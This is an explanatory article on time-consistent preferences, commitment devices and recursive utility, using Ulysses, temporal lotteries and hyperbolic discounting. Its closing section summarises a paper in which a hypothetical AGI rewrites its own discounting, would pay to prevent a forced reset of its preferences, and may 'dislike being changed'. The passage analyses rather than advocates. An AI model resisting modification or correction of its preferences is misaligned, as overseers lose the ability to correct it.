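# Time-consistent preferences and the incentive to bind or change one's future self

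## What it means for preferences to be consistent over time

In decision theory, an agent has time-consistent preferences when it will later make the choices it now wants itself to make. Economists and philosophers also call this dynamic consistency. It matters when a decision comes in stages, as with saving for retirement, quitting smoking or holding to a price in a negotiation. People who expect to follow today's plan can leave their later choices open, but those who expect to abandon it may want to lock the savings away or hand the cigarettes to a friend. Theorists of dynamic choice study when it makes sense to restrict one's own future choices in this way, and their standard example is Homer's story of Ulysses and the Sirens.

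### One voyage as a decision tree

Ulysses, or Odysseus, is sailing home to Ithaca and must pass an island where the Sirens sing. Their song makes sailors want to stay, and the ones who stay never leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out his problem as a small decision tree. Each branching point, or node, in such a tree is a moment of choice, each branch is an option open at that moment, and each end point is an outcome. (Many trees also have nodes at which chance picks the branch. This one has none.)

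```
BEFORE SAILING              AT THE ISLAND        OUTCOME

order the ropes  ------------------------------  home, with humiliation

sail unbound  ------------  sail on  ----------  home, no humiliation
                       \
                        --  stay  -------------  the island for good
```

A plan specifies an option for every choice the agent might face. Ulysses has three plans: have the crew tie him to the mast, sail unbound and keep going, or sail unbound and stay.

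Ulysses' preferences have to be specified by time because he ranks the outcomes differently at different decision nodes. Before sailing, he most prefers to get home without the humiliation of being tied to the mast, then to get home tied to it, and last to stay on the island. At the island, hearing the song, he would rather stay than go home.

An agent's preferences are time-consistent if any plan it ranks at least as high as every other at the start remains that way as the agent follows it. That is, at every node the plan can reach, the agent's ranking at that node puts the rest of the plan at least as high as anything else it could do. Ulysses' preferences are not time-consistent. Before sailing, he ranks highest the plan to sail unbound to the island and then sail on, but when he reaches the island he ranks "stay" above "sail on".

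The definition covers only nodes that the plan can reach, so an agent may pass in one tree just because its favourite plan happens to avoid the place where it would change its mind. To call the *preferences* consistent is to claim that the agent would pass in every tree it might face. The definition also allows a plan to depend on news. If Ulysses plans to sail on in fair weather and drop anchor in a storm, and a storm comes, he follows his plan by dropping anchor. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) excluded surprises by asking whether a person free to reconsider will obey an earlier plan even when everything, including the person's future desires, has turned out as expected.

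Shefrin (2025) describes two ordinary ways people reverse their earlier preferences. They put a task off until tomorrow and then put it off again, or they decide in advance which risks they will accept and then change their minds as events unfold. The first reversal comes from delay and the second from risk, and the two need separate treatment.

This inconsistency gives Ulysses a reason to bind himself, that is, to remove or penalise options his later self would otherwise have. To illustrate the strength of that reason with invented numbers, suppose that before sailing he values getting home without humiliation at 10, getting home tied to the mast at 8, and staying on the island at 0. If he sails unbound, he will stay on the island whatever he intended when he set out, so sailing unbound is worth 0 to him. The ropes are therefore worth 8 to him, and he would give up anything worth less than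 that to have them.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Decision theorists sort agents by how they deal with a coming change of preference, and the same tree separates the types.

A naive Ulysses assumes he can follow any path through his decision tree. He picks the one with the best ending and sails unbound, intending to go home, but he hears the song and stays. He may know that the song will change what he wants; according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his mistake is leaving that knowledge out of his decision. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) describes naivety differently. Its naive sailors believe they are choosing between a short route and a long one. They don't know they will face another choice at the island, so their decision tree doesn't include it, and they too end up on the island.

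A sophisticated Ulysses reasons backwards. He predicts that if he reaches the island untied he will stay, so he rules out sailing on from there. That leaves a choice between the mast and the island, and he has himself tied to the mast. If there were no mast, he would look for the best plan among those he would actually carry out. Hammond's sophisticated sailor, who has no ropes, takes a detour out of earshot and gets home late.

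A resolute Ulysses sails unbound, hears the song, and sails on because that was his plan. He is the only one of the three who reaches the outcome they all ranked first before sailing.

There are two reasons to doubt that anyone could be resolute in this tree. The first is willpower. In Hammond's telling, no sailor who had heard the Sirens ever found the strength to leave, and if that is also true of Ulysses, the resolute plan is not available to him. The second is conceptual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions what it could mean to choose against one's own preferences for the sake of an earlier plan, since a preference is supposed to cover everything the agent cares about at the time. If Ulysses places great weight on keeping his word, that weight belongs in his ranking of the outcomes at the island, and he may simply prefer to sail on. According to the encyclopedia, defenders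 of resolute choice are mostly concerned with agents whose attitude to risk makes them want to depart from their plans, not with cases like his. Where the attitudes themselves have changed, as his have, resolute choice on its account gives the same advice as sophisticated choice.

Strotz's own typology was slightly different, and his labels are still used. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) restates it for an agent who acts at a series of dates. A "spendthrift", or naive agent, works out the best plan afresh at each date and carries out only its first step. A "precommitter" works out the best plan once and can hold all later selves to it. A "thrift" cannot bind its later selves, so at each date it picks the best action given what they will actually do. The precommitter and the thrift are both sophisticated agents, since a sophisticated agent binds its later selves when it can and otherwise plans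 around them. A precommitter differs from a resolute agent, who keeps to the plan without being bound to it.

Calling an agent "naive" does not mean that it does worse than other types. He and Zhou point out that there is no common standard for ranking the types, because the selves at different dates disagree about what counts as doing well. They cite a result by Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin in which a sophisticated agent expects its later selves to give in, so it gives in too early and does worse over the long run than a naive one.

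The sophisticated Ulysses also shows that an agent can behave consistently without having consistent preferences. He plans to order the ropes, orders them, and passes the island as planned, so someone who observed only his behaviour would see no inconsistency. Yet his preferences are as inconsistent as those of the naive Ulysses. Hammond defines dynamic consistency as a match between what an agent plans to do at later nodes and what it actually does there. He remarks that a theorist who records only actual behaviour at each node will always find it consistent, since there is no plan for it to contradict. Whether an agent has a reason to bind itself depends on how it ranks its options at each date.

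Ulysses's success at getting home does not settle whether he is a model of rationality. He gets 8 when the decision tree included an outcome worth 10. Some philosophers count this against him because, although he chooses well at the shore, his whole sequence of choices is worse than one he could have made had his later self cooperated. Others think it unfair to blame a person at one moment for what he will want at another. Strotz went further and doubted that there is a single person to assess. He compared someone making choices over time to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate, each with his own favourites.

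### Changing the options and changing the chooser

The ropes limit what the later Ulysses can do without changing what he wants, which is why he begs the crew to untie him, and why in Homer he has told them beforehand to answer any such plea by tightening the knots. Strotz, who used those lines as the epigraph of his paper, observed that people should expect to regret a commitment later, since otherwise it would have had no purpose. His everyday examples include savings clubs with poor rates of return and his own university salary, which he chose to receive over twelve months instead of nine even though he could have used the interest. A commitment can also work by attaching a large enough penalty to the unwanted option, without making it impossible.

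The other way to influence a later self is self-modification, which means changing its preferences or the rule by which it decides. Homer's story has an example, which Hammond includes in his trees. Before the sorceress Circe suggests tying Ulysses to the mast, she suggests wax for everyone's ears, including his. The wax removes none of his options. He could still steer for the island, but he will not want to, because the wax keeps out the song that would have changed his preferences. The drawback is that he never hears the song.

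Strotz made a related distinction when he wrote about how children learn thrift. Sometimes training changes a person's tastes so deeply that the pull towards immediate pleasure disappears. Sometimes it only teaches the person to plan and behave consistently, while the old tastes remain and occasionally lead to what he called "splurges, binges, and extravagances". In the terms used here, the first kind of training makes the preferences themselves time-consistent, while the second changes only the decision rule.

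An agent may want a proposed binding or modification of its later self, be indifferent to it, or be willing to give something up to prevent it. Its attitude depends on how much more or less the voyage is worth with the change than without it, judged by the agent's ranking before sailing and a correct forecast of what the later self will do. The table makes this comparison for two versions of Ulysses, using the same invented numbers for both. The song will win one of them over. The other will enjoy it and still prefer to go home, so his preferences on this voyage are time-consistent. Each figure is the gain or loss compared with sailing unbound and unchanged.

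| Change on offer before sailing | The song will win him over | The song will leave him unmoved |
|---|---|---|
| Ropes at the mast | +8 | −2 |
| A lock on the rudder that rules out the island, with no humiliation | +10 | 0 |
| A potion that takes away the song's power over him | +10 | 0 |
| A potion that gives him a lasting taste for the island | 0 | −10 |

The consistent Ulysses gains nothing from any item on the list, but he is indifferent to some and would pay to avoid others. He does not care about the rudder lock, since it removes an option he was never going to use. He would pay up to 2 to avoid the ropes, but only because they are humiliating; he doesn't mind losing the option of staying. He would pay up to 10 to keep the last potion out of his cup, because it would turn him into the other Ulysses. If someone slipped it to him and he found out before sailing, he would want the ropes,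 which would recover 8 of the 10. An agent with no reason to change its later self can still have a strong reason to stop other people from changing it.

The figures depend on Ulysses knowing what he will want and what circumstances he will face. Strotz thought that uncertainty about both explains why people do not bind themselves more often. People will give something up to commit themselves, he wrote, but also to keep a wider range of choices open.

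### Two motives for binding

The modern study of binding goes back to two papers of the mid-1950s. Strotz's concerned conflict with oneself, in which a person who foresees disobeying today's plan may give something up to make disobedience impossible. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) concerned influence over someone else, and argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In its example, a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for it, or else forfeit $5,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so a seller who learns of the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer's preferences are consistent over time, since without the penalty he would rather pay $19,000 than go without the house, both before and after the bet. Schelling adds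 that the bet is a needless loss of flexibility unless the seller can see it. Binding oneself against a later change of mind can work even if nobody else notices.

If no other party is involved and an agent's later self will choose what the agent now wants, the agent apparently gains nothing by constraining or changing that self. Removing an option the later self would have ignored makes no difference, and removing one it would have used takes away something the agent now wants it to have. Changing its preferences either leaves its choices as they were or replaces them with choices the agent now ranks no higher. Strotz reached this conclusion for binding in the one situation he could describe exactly, that of a person who discounts all future dates at a constant rate. He called this the "harmony case" and held that precommitment is never attractive to such a person. His model left out risk,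 but most decisions worth binding oneself over involve some. Extending the conclusion to those decisions requires a way to describe gambles that unfold over time and a few axioms about how an agent ranks them.

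## Temporal lotteries: the case in which binding oneself has no value

In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced temporal lotteries, which describe a gamble by the date its uncertainty resolves as well as by its payoffs and probabilities. *Risk in a simple temporal framework for expected utility theory* (Pope and Selten, 2010) explains why the date can matter. A woman is deciding whether to take a business opportunity that will bring a fixed gain or a fixed loss at date 10. If she learns the result at date 1, she has nine periods to borrow against the gain or cut her spending ahead of the loss. Learning at date 9 leaves her almost no time to plan. Someone who buys a lottery ticket, however, may want to learn the result later, because much of what he gets for two dollars is the hope of a million.

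### Building the gambles backwards

Kreps and Porteus construct temporal lotteries backward from the last date, T. A temporal lottery at T is an ordinary lottery over payoffs. At any earlier date, it is a lottery over pairs of a payoff at that date and a temporal lottery starting at the next date.

```
D_T = all lotteries over final payoffs z
D_t = all lotteries over pairs (z, d), where z is a payoff at date t
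      and d is a temporal lottery in D_(t+1)
```

Suppose, for example, that an agent gets nothing today and a fair coin determines whether they get a prize tomorrow. If the coin lands today, the agent holds a lottery over two pairs, one with nothing now and certainly a prize tomorrow, the other with nothing now and certainly no prize tomorrow. If the coin lands tomorrow, the agent holds a single pair for certain, with nothing now and a coin toss tomorrow. The final probabilities are the same, but these are two different members of D_0. They would be the same under reduction, the assumption that a gamble in several stages equals the one-stage gamble with the same final probabilities, but Kreps and Porteus do not assume reduction across dates.

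We can add choice by replacing the d in each pair with a menu M, a set of temporal lotteries from which the agent will pick tomorrow. A gamble leaves the agent nothing to decide exactly when every menu in it contains a single lottery.

### Four axioms and a formula

Write p ≽_t q when the agent, at date t, ranks p at least as high as q. Its rankings satisfy four axioms.

1. Order. At each date the agent can compare any two temporal lotteries, and its comparisons are transitive: if p ≽_t q and q ≽_t r, then p ≽_t r.
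2. Continuity. The ranking has no jumps. If every lottery in a sequence is at least as good as q, so is the lottery that the sequence approaches, and likewise for "at most as good".
3. Substitution. For any r and any α strictly between 0 and 1, p ≽_t q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽_t αq + (1 − α)r. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone.
4. Temporal consistency. For any payoff z and any continuations d and d′, (z, d) ≽_t (z, d′) if and only if d ≽_(t+1) d′.

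The third is the independence axiom of ordinary expected utility theory, applied only to risks that resolve at the same date. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren point out in *Subjective Recursive Expected Utility* that this restriction makes it weaker than the ordinary axiom for an agent that cares about when risks resolve.

The fourth axiom matters most here. It requires that if two courses of action bring the same payoff today and differ only in what follows, the agent ranks them the same way today as it will tomorrow. Ulysses violates this axiom if he prefers to sail past the Sirens before he hears their song but prefers to steer toward them once he hears it.

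An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks temporal lotteries as if it were computing utility backwards from the last date:

```
last date:      U_T(z)    = u(z)
earlier dates:  U_t(z, d) = W_t(z, E_d[U_(t+1)])
```

E_d[U_(t+1)] is the expected value of tomorrow's utility under the continuation d. The function W_t, called the aggregator, combines this expected value with today's payoff and is strictly increasing in the expected value. At each date the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected U_t. Economists call this recursive utility and shorten the formula to U(c, E[U′]), where c is today's consumption and U′ is tomorrow's utility.

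The formula follows from the axioms. By the first three, at each date there is a utility function whose expected value ranks that date's lotteries, as in ordinary expected utility theory. So tomorrow's self ranks continuations by E_d[U_(t+1)]. For a fixed payoff z today, temporal consistency requires today's utility U_t(z, d) to rank the continuations in the same order. U_t(z, d) must therefore be a strictly increasing transformation of E_d[U_(t+1)], and that transformation is the aggregator.

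The axioms allow the aggregator to be either linear or curved in expected future utility, x. If it has the form v(z) + βx, where β is a constant discount factor, the agent adds up discounted expected utilities, as in Strotz's harmony case but with risk added. If it is curved in x, the agent is just as consistent but also cares about when it learns the outcomes of lotteries.

The formula extends to menus. In *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, Kreps and Porteus (1979) showed that one can work backwards from the last stage of a decision problem and value each stage with the same functions that represent the original preferences. The value of a menu is then the value of its best item.

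### Why the agent turns down the ropes

Suppose the agent receives c today and will choose tomorrow from a menu M. Let V(d) = E_d[U_(t+1)] be the value of option d to tomorrow's self. Someone now offers to cut the menu to a nonempty subset N for a price k, which the agent would pay out of today's payoff.

1. If the agent declines, tomorrow's self picks the option with the highest V in M. Call it d*.
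2. Today's self values each option d at W(c, V(d)). Because W rises with V(d), today's self also ranks d* highest. This step depends on temporal consistency.
3. So declining is worth W(c, V(d*)) today.
4. If the agent accepts, tomorrow's self picks some option n from N. That option was in M as well, so V(n) ≤ V(d*).
5. Even if the restriction were free, accepting would be worth W(c, V(n)), which is at most W(c, V(d*)). The agent is indifferent if N still has an option as good as d*, and worse off if it does not.
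6. With the price, accepting is worth W(c − k, V(n)). This is less than W(c, V(n)), and so less than the value of declining. The agent turns the offer down.

The sixth step assumes only that the agent would rather keep k, other things being equal. The argument also covers binding by penalties, because lowering the value of one option without changing the others cannot raise the value of the best option.

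Removing options from future menus still cannot benefit the agent when chance decides which menu it will face, or when the menus are many dates away. If chance decides, removing options lowers the value of some menus or leaves them all unchanged, so their expected value falls or stays the same. If the menus are many dates away, the effect reaches the present through a series of aggregators that all rise with future utility, so a loss at the far date cannot become a gain today. This part of the argument needs only a weaker assumption than the full substitution axiom, namely that making one branch of a gamble worse never makes the whole gamble better for the agent.

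Self-modification has no value for much the same reason. Suppose a potion would replace tomorrow's ranking V with another ranking R. The altered self will pick r, the option in the menu M that R ranks highest. Since r is in M, V(r) ≤ V(d*). Today's self still judges by V, so drinking the potion gives it at most W(c, V(d*)), which it can get without drinking. If, for example, M contains an option with V = 1 and another with V = 0, and the potion reverses the agent's taste for them, drinking it lowers today's value from W(c, 1) to W(c, 0). A potion that only made the agent like its favourite more would not change its choice, so the agent would be indifferent to drinking it.

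If the change is permanent, so that altered selves make every later choice, the comparison is between whole policies, that is, rules for what to do after every possible history. The unaltered selves could have followed any policy that the altered selves follow, and they already follow the one that today's self ranks highest, so today's self gains nothing from the change. This result does not cover changes that give the agent new abilities. A drug that made the agent stronger, for example, would add options, and the agent might well pay for it.

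### What the proof takes for granted

Besides the axioms, the proof relies on four assumptions about the agent and its situation.

1. The agent values a menu only by its best element. Options it will not choose count for nothing, so removing them changes nothing. An agent that finds unchosen options tempting, or simply likes having them, does not fit.
2. The agent's memory is intact. Tomorrow's self knows what has happened and which menu it is facing, so it can do its part in the best policy.
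3. The world does not react to the agent's dispositions. Cutting the menu removes options without changing the payoffs or probabilities of those that remain.
4. The later self really has the stated preferences. It will choose by V, the ranking from which today's self computed its value.

The third assumption fails for Schelling's house buyer because his bet changes what the seller will accept. The house at the lower price was not on his original menu, so the fourth step of the proof does not apply.

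The fourth assumption is easy to miss, because a theorist can define later preferences so that they are automatically consistent with earlier ones. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren start from a single ranking at the first date. They define a later ranking by taking two trees that differ only in what happens after some point and asking which the agent prefers at the start. One of their axioms guarantees that the answer does not depend on the rest of the tree. The agent therefore cannot disagree with its earlier self, since its later ranking is just its first ranking applied to a smaller tree. This construction does not show that the agent will actually choose by that ranking when the time comes. Ulysses has an orderly ranking at the shore, and a theorist could derive from it what he "prefers" at the island, but he would still stay there once he arrived.

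Tastes can change without violating time consistency. Klibanoff and Ozdenoren note that the most general version of the Kreps–Porteus model lets utility depend on past payoffs, so it can represent habits. Someone who will want more coffee next month because she drinks it now can still be time-consistent if she now ranks her options after a month of coffee the same way she will rank them then.

### Paying to learn sooner

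An agent can gain nothing from binding its future self and still have a strong incentive to change when it gets news. Suppose it receives nothing today, so its aggregator depends only on expected future utility x, and equals x². Tomorrow's utility will be 1 or 0 with equal probability.

If the coin lands today, the agent already knows tomorrow's utility when it applies the aggregator. It gets 1² = 1 or 0² = 0, which average 0.5. If the coin lands tomorrow, the agent today applies the aggregator to an expected utility of 0.5 and gets 0.5² = 0.25. So early resolution is worth twice as much as late resolution, although the chance of winning is the same.

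An early toss with a chance p of winning is worth p to the agent, so it would accept any early toss with a winning chance above 25% in place of a late toss at 50%. It would therefore give up almost half its chance of winning to find out sooner.

The agent has a choice if tomorrow's menu also contains a safe option with utility 0.4. If the coin has not landed by the time the agent must choose, tomorrow's self compares 0.5 with 0.4 and keeps the gamble. Today's self compares 0.25 with 0.16 and wants tomorrow's self to keep it too. Squaring changes the numbers but keeps their order, so the agent gains nothing from having either option removed. Removing the safe option would make no difference, and removing the gamble would lower today's value by 0.09.

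If the coin lands early, the safe option becomes useful, because the agent can switch to it after losing. The table compares the x² agent with a timing-neutral agent whose aggregator is x.

| Situation | Aggregator | Coin lands early | Coin lands late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble only | x | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gamble only | x² | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Gamble or safe 0.4 | x | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Gamble or safe 0.4 | x² | 0.58 | 0.25 |

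Both agents gain from early news when they can act on it. Only the x² agent gains from news it cannot use.

An aggregator with the opposite curvature produces the opposite preference. With √x, early resolution is still worth 0.5, but late resolution is worth about 0.71, so the agent would pay to have the toss postponed. Suppose the result arrives in a sealed letter that the agent need not open. The agent has no reason to lock the letter away, because tomorrow's self will open it only if today's self would want it to. The agent might pay for a different temporal lottery, with news at a different date, but it will not pay to keep its later self from choosing among the lotteries it has.

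Pope and Selten doubt that the Kreps–Porteus formula describes such tastes well. They think the date of resolution should matter less as one outcome approaches certainty, and they argue that a Kreps–Porteus utility can have this property only if it ignores dates altogether. In their argument, they treat the utility of a gamble that resolves at a given date as the average of the utilities of its outcomes at that date. The x² agent does not average in this way when the toss is late. With a chance p of winning, it values the early toss at p and the late toss at p², and the gap shrinks to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, as Pope and Selten think it should.

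Their complaint about substitution is harder to dismiss. People hope, worry and make plans while they wait for a result, and those feelings and plans may depend on the whole range of possible outcomes. Mixing in a third lottery could therefore change how a person feels about the first two. An agent might violate the substitution axiom for this reason and still have no use for binding, as long as making one branch worse never made the whole gamble better.

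### The price of not caring about timing

An axiom of indifference to timing would rule out paying for news one cannot use, which many people find odd. It would also require the agent to value an even chance that future utility is x or y the same whether it learns the outcome early or late: ½W(x) + ½W(y) = W(½x + ½y). This holds for all x and y only if W is a straight line. The agent then adds up expected utilities, so a single curve has to describe both its attitude to risk and its attitude to variation over time, which seem quite different.

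Economists measure the attitude to risk by relative risk aversion (RRA), which is higher the more strongly someone dislikes gambles over a given share of consumption. They measure the attitude to uneven consumption over time by the elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS). Someone with a high EIS readily consumes less this year in return for more next year. For an agent that adds up discounted expected utilities of the standard power form, RRA equals 1/EIS. Such an agent with an RRA of 10 must have an EIS of 0.1, so if it strongly dislikes gambles it must also be very reluctant to move consumption between years, though there is no obvious reason why the two should go together.

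*Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) sets out the resulting conflict between three features an economist might want in a model: time-consistent preferences, attitudes to time and risk that can vary independently, and indifference to when risk resolves. No standard model has all three across all possible gambles. The table shows which features each of three leading models keeps.

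| Model | Time-consistent | Separate attitudes to time and risk | Indifferent to timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted expected utility | yes | no | yes |
| Epstein–Zin recursive utility | yes | partly | only if RRA = 1/EIS |
| Dynamic ordinal certainty equivalent (DOCE) | only in special cases | yes | yes |

Epstein–Zin utility is a widely used special case of the Kreps–Porteus formula, with one parameter for RRA and another for EIS. The separation is only partial because the two parameters together also determine the agent's preference about when uncertainty is resolved. The agent prefers early resolution whenever RRA is greater than 1/EIS, so raising RRA with EIS fixed also strengthens the preference for early resolution.

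The DOCE model, which Larry Selden and an earlier co-author axiomatised in 1978, gives up consistency instead. For each future date, the agent finds the certainty equivalent of consumption, meaning the sure amount it would accept in place of the gamble. It then adds up the discounted utilities of these amounts. The calculation uses only the probabilities for each date, so it doesn't matter when the agent learns the outcome.

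An invented example shows how this leads to a change of mind. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent values sure consumption one for one at every date and judges gambles by the average square root of consumption. A coin will land next year. On tails, the agent gets nothing next year and 100 the year after. On heads, it must choose between plan A, which gives 16 next year and nothing the year after, and plan B, which gives nothing next year and 9 the year after.

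```
BEFORE THE TOSS
plan A:  next year   (½·√16 + ½·√0)²  =  4
         year after  (½·√0 + ½·√100)² = 25        total 29
plan B:  next year   (½·√0 + ½·√0)²   =  0
         year after  (½·√9 + ½·√100)² = 42.25     total 42.25

AFTER HEADS
plan A:  16 + 0 = 16
plan B:   0 + 9 =  9
```

Before the toss, the agent prefers B because B narrows the gap between the 100 it would get on tails and the very little it would get on heads. Once the coin has come up heads, the agent can no longer get the 100, so there is no gap to narrow and it prefers A. Its ranking is sensible at each date, but before the toss it would give up as much as 13.25 units of consumption to commit to B.

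Kubler and colleagues found conditions under which the conflict disappears. They studied a consumer who divides her wealth between spending and investment at each date, using standard power functions for her attitudes to time and risk. Her DOCE choices are time-consistent exactly when the best available portfolio has the same certainty-equivalent return at every point she might reach on a given date. She then learns nothing about future returns from her luck so far, so she has no reason to revise her plan. Returns that are independent and identically distributed over time meet this condition, for example. An Epstein–Zin consumer with the same attitudes would make the same choices under this condition, though the two still differ over when they would like to learn the outcome.

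A related conflict arises when an agent does not know the odds. *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Recursive Models of Ambiguity Aversion* (Strzalecki, 2013) studies recursive models of agents that dislike unknown probabilities. In one of these models, maxmin expected utility, the agent judges each option by the least favourable probabilities it thinks possible. Within the broad family the paper considers, only this model makes the agent indifferent to when uncertainty is resolved.

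### How large the two costs are

An economist who wants to separate attitudes to time and risk must choose between a time-consistent agent that will pay for early news and an agent that doesn't care when news arrives but will change its mind. Researchers have estimated the size of both drawbacks, mostly by calculating them from models.

Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014) measure the preference for early news in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?* They define the timing premium as the largest share of consumption, now and at every later date, that an agent would give up to have all risk resolved next month. The agent cannot use the news to change its consumption. They compute the premium for Epstein–Zin agents in models that economists use to explain share prices, including Ravi Bansal and Amir Yaron's long-run risk model, in which small changes in the growth rate of consumption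 persist for years.

| Consumption growth | RRA | EIS | Timing premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run risk, constant volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 23% or 29% |
| Long-run risk, changing volatility | 7.5 or 10 | 1.5 | 24% or 31% |
| Independent from month to month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Independent from month to month | 10 | 0.1 | 0.0% |

The figures in the table use a monthly discount factor of 0.998. In the last row, RRA equals 1/EIS, so the agent does not care when uncertainty resolves. The high premia come from persistence in growth as well as from the agent's tastes. With the same RRA and EIS, independent growth cuts the premium to about a third of its size.

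Epstein and colleagues find it implausible that anyone would give up a quarter or more of a lifetime's consumption for news of no practical use, though they admit that this judgement rests on introspection. They argue that a recursive model cannot explain such a choice as a way to relieve anxiety. If waiting for a result makes a risk hard to bear, a person's willingness to bear it will change as the result approaches, and recursive utility rules out this form of dynamic inconsistency. Kreps and Porteus suggested instead that the agent may use the news for plans that the model leaves out. Epstein and colleagues accept this in principle but want a concrete account of how it could produce so large a premium.

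When they wrote, they knew of no experiment that had measured the strength of the preference. *Measuring preferences over the temporal resolution of consumption uncertainty* (Meissner and Pfeiffer, 2022) later reported one. Subjects gave up around 5% of their total consumption on average to resolve all uncertainty immediately, and according to Kubler and colleagues roughly 40% of them were indifferent to timing. The gap between 5% and 30% does not prove much by itself, since a laboratory cannot reproduce the risks of a lifetime. But Meissner and Pfeiffer also measured each subject's attitudes to time and risk separately and computed the premium that recursive utility would predict from them. The predicted and measured premia were negatively correlated, which is more damaging to recursive utility because it concerns the link between the attitudes and not just the size of the premium.

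Another experiment gives the model some support. In *Do Individuals Have Preferences Used in Macro-Finance Models?*, most subjects preferred early resolution and most also had an RRA above 1/EIS, as the theory predicts. The two results are compatible, because the model may correctly predict what most people prefer but poorly predict which individuals care most.

To measure the loss from giving up consistency, Kubler and colleagues compared a resolute DOCE agent, which keeps to its first plan, with a sophisticated one that has the same tastes. They judged both by the agent's preferences at the first date and expressed the difference as a percentage of consumption. When the difference is small, it is roughly what the sophisticated agent would pay at the start for a device that bound all its later selves.

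Their main estimates use a simple two-state model of asset returns, fitted to historical data, with 60 yearly periods, a discount factor of 0.96 and an RRA of 10. With an EIS between 0.5 and 0.75, the loss is about 1% or less. They consider this range more realistic, citing a study of individual consumers that put the EIS between 0.5 and 0.8. With an EIS of 1.5, which is common in long-run risk models, the loss is about 4% according to their introduction but about 7% according to their discussion of the simulation. Even 4% is not negligible for a device that only holds the agent to its own plan.

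The loss also grows as the safe interest rate varies more. In separate simulations with 30 periods, an RRA of 5 and an EIS of 0.5, the loss stayed low when the rate varied between −10% and +10%, but reached about 8% when it varied between −30% and +30%. These percentages are not directly comparable with the timing premia of Epstein and colleagues, who used much richer models of consumption growth. When RRA equals 1/EIS, the DOCE agent maximises expected utility, and both the loss and the timing premium are zero.

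## An agent whose discounting changes with delay

The argument that binding has no value depends on temporal consistency, the axiom that today's self ranks tomorrow's options as tomorrow's self will. An agent can violate this axiom simply by discounting at a rate that changes with the delay, even if it faces no risk and what it enjoys stays the same.

Most economic models use exponential discounting, which computer scientists call geometric. A payoff t periods away counts for δ^t times its face value, where δ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Suppose that next period the agent will choose between receiving X immediately and receiving Y one period later. Today it prefers X if δX > δ²Y, and next period it will prefer X if X > δY. Dividing the first condition by δ gives the second, so the agent's present and future selves always agree.

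Exponential discounting is the only rule based on delay alone that guarantees an agent won't change its mind as time passes. Let d(t) be the weight on a payoff t periods away. As two payoffs one period apart get closer, the agent compares them using weights at shorter delays. It is certain never to change its mind only if the ratio d(t + 1)/d(t) is the same at every delay. Calling that ratio δ gives d(t) = δ^t × d(0), which is exponential discounting.

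### Sixteen on Tuesday or thirty on Wednesday

*An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) is about how an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that can reason about any subject, would behave if it did not discount exponentially. The paper's example applies to any agent and uses the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, in which a payoff t days away has weight 1/(1 + t). On Monday the agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between a payoff of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday.

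| Day of evaluation | 16 on Tuesday | 30 on Wednesday | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | 16 on Tuesday |

Monday's self values the outcome at 8 if it leaves the choice open and at 10 if it can force Tuesday's self to wait. It would therefore pay up to 2 on Monday to bind Tuesday's self, or give up as much as 6 of Wednesday's 30. A fine of slightly more than 1 for taking the 16 on Tuesday would also work, because Tuesday's self would then wait and never have to pay it. A naive agent would not pay for any of these devices, since it expects to wait anyway.

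The example assumes that the agent cannot borrow or lend money. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent that can do both at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially. At a low rate, such an agent would choose the 30 even on Tuesday and borrow against it.

Economists often replace hyperbolic discounting with quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which gives payoffs in successive periods the weights 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³ and so on. If β is below 1, the agent discounts exponentially but also multiplies the value of every delayed payoff by β. It changes its mind only when a payoff becomes immediate. With β = ½ and δ = 1, Tuesday's self again compares 16 with 15 and takes the 16. Monday's self values the two payments at 8 and 15, so with these weights binding is worth 7 to Monday's self.

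### Anchoring the weights to Monday

An agent that can rewrite its own preferences has another remedy. Miller and Yampolskiy let it change its weights to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the time since it made the change. If it makes the change on Monday, m is 0 that day and its weights are the same as before. On Tuesday m is 1, so the 16 has weight 1/2 and the 30 has weight 1/3. The agent values them at 8 and 10, just as it did on Monday, so it waits for the 30.

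For this one choice, the rewrite is worth 2 to Monday's self, the same as binding. But it also makes every later choice turn out the way Monday's self would want, including choices Monday's self cannot foresee.

The agent wants to make this change only once. If someone offered on Tuesday to reset m to 0, the anchored agent would refuse, because the reset agent would take the 16, which the anchored agent values at 8, and lose the 30, which it values at 10. It would pay up to 4 on Tuesday to prevent a forced reset, because Tuesday's money now has a weight of only 1/2. The anchored agent's preferences are time-consistent, so it has no reason to bind or rewrite itself further. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) likewise concludes that an agent that can modify itself and discounts exponentially from the start will not choose to change its utility function or its discounting.

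Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not make the change, at least at first. One is that it may be unable to, perhaps because its designers locked its utility function to keep it safe. Another is that it may dislike being changed. They compare this to a person who wants to marry someone very charitable but is annoyed that such people often put strangers ahead of their families. That person might refuse to have the annoyance removed because removing it would change too much of who they are.

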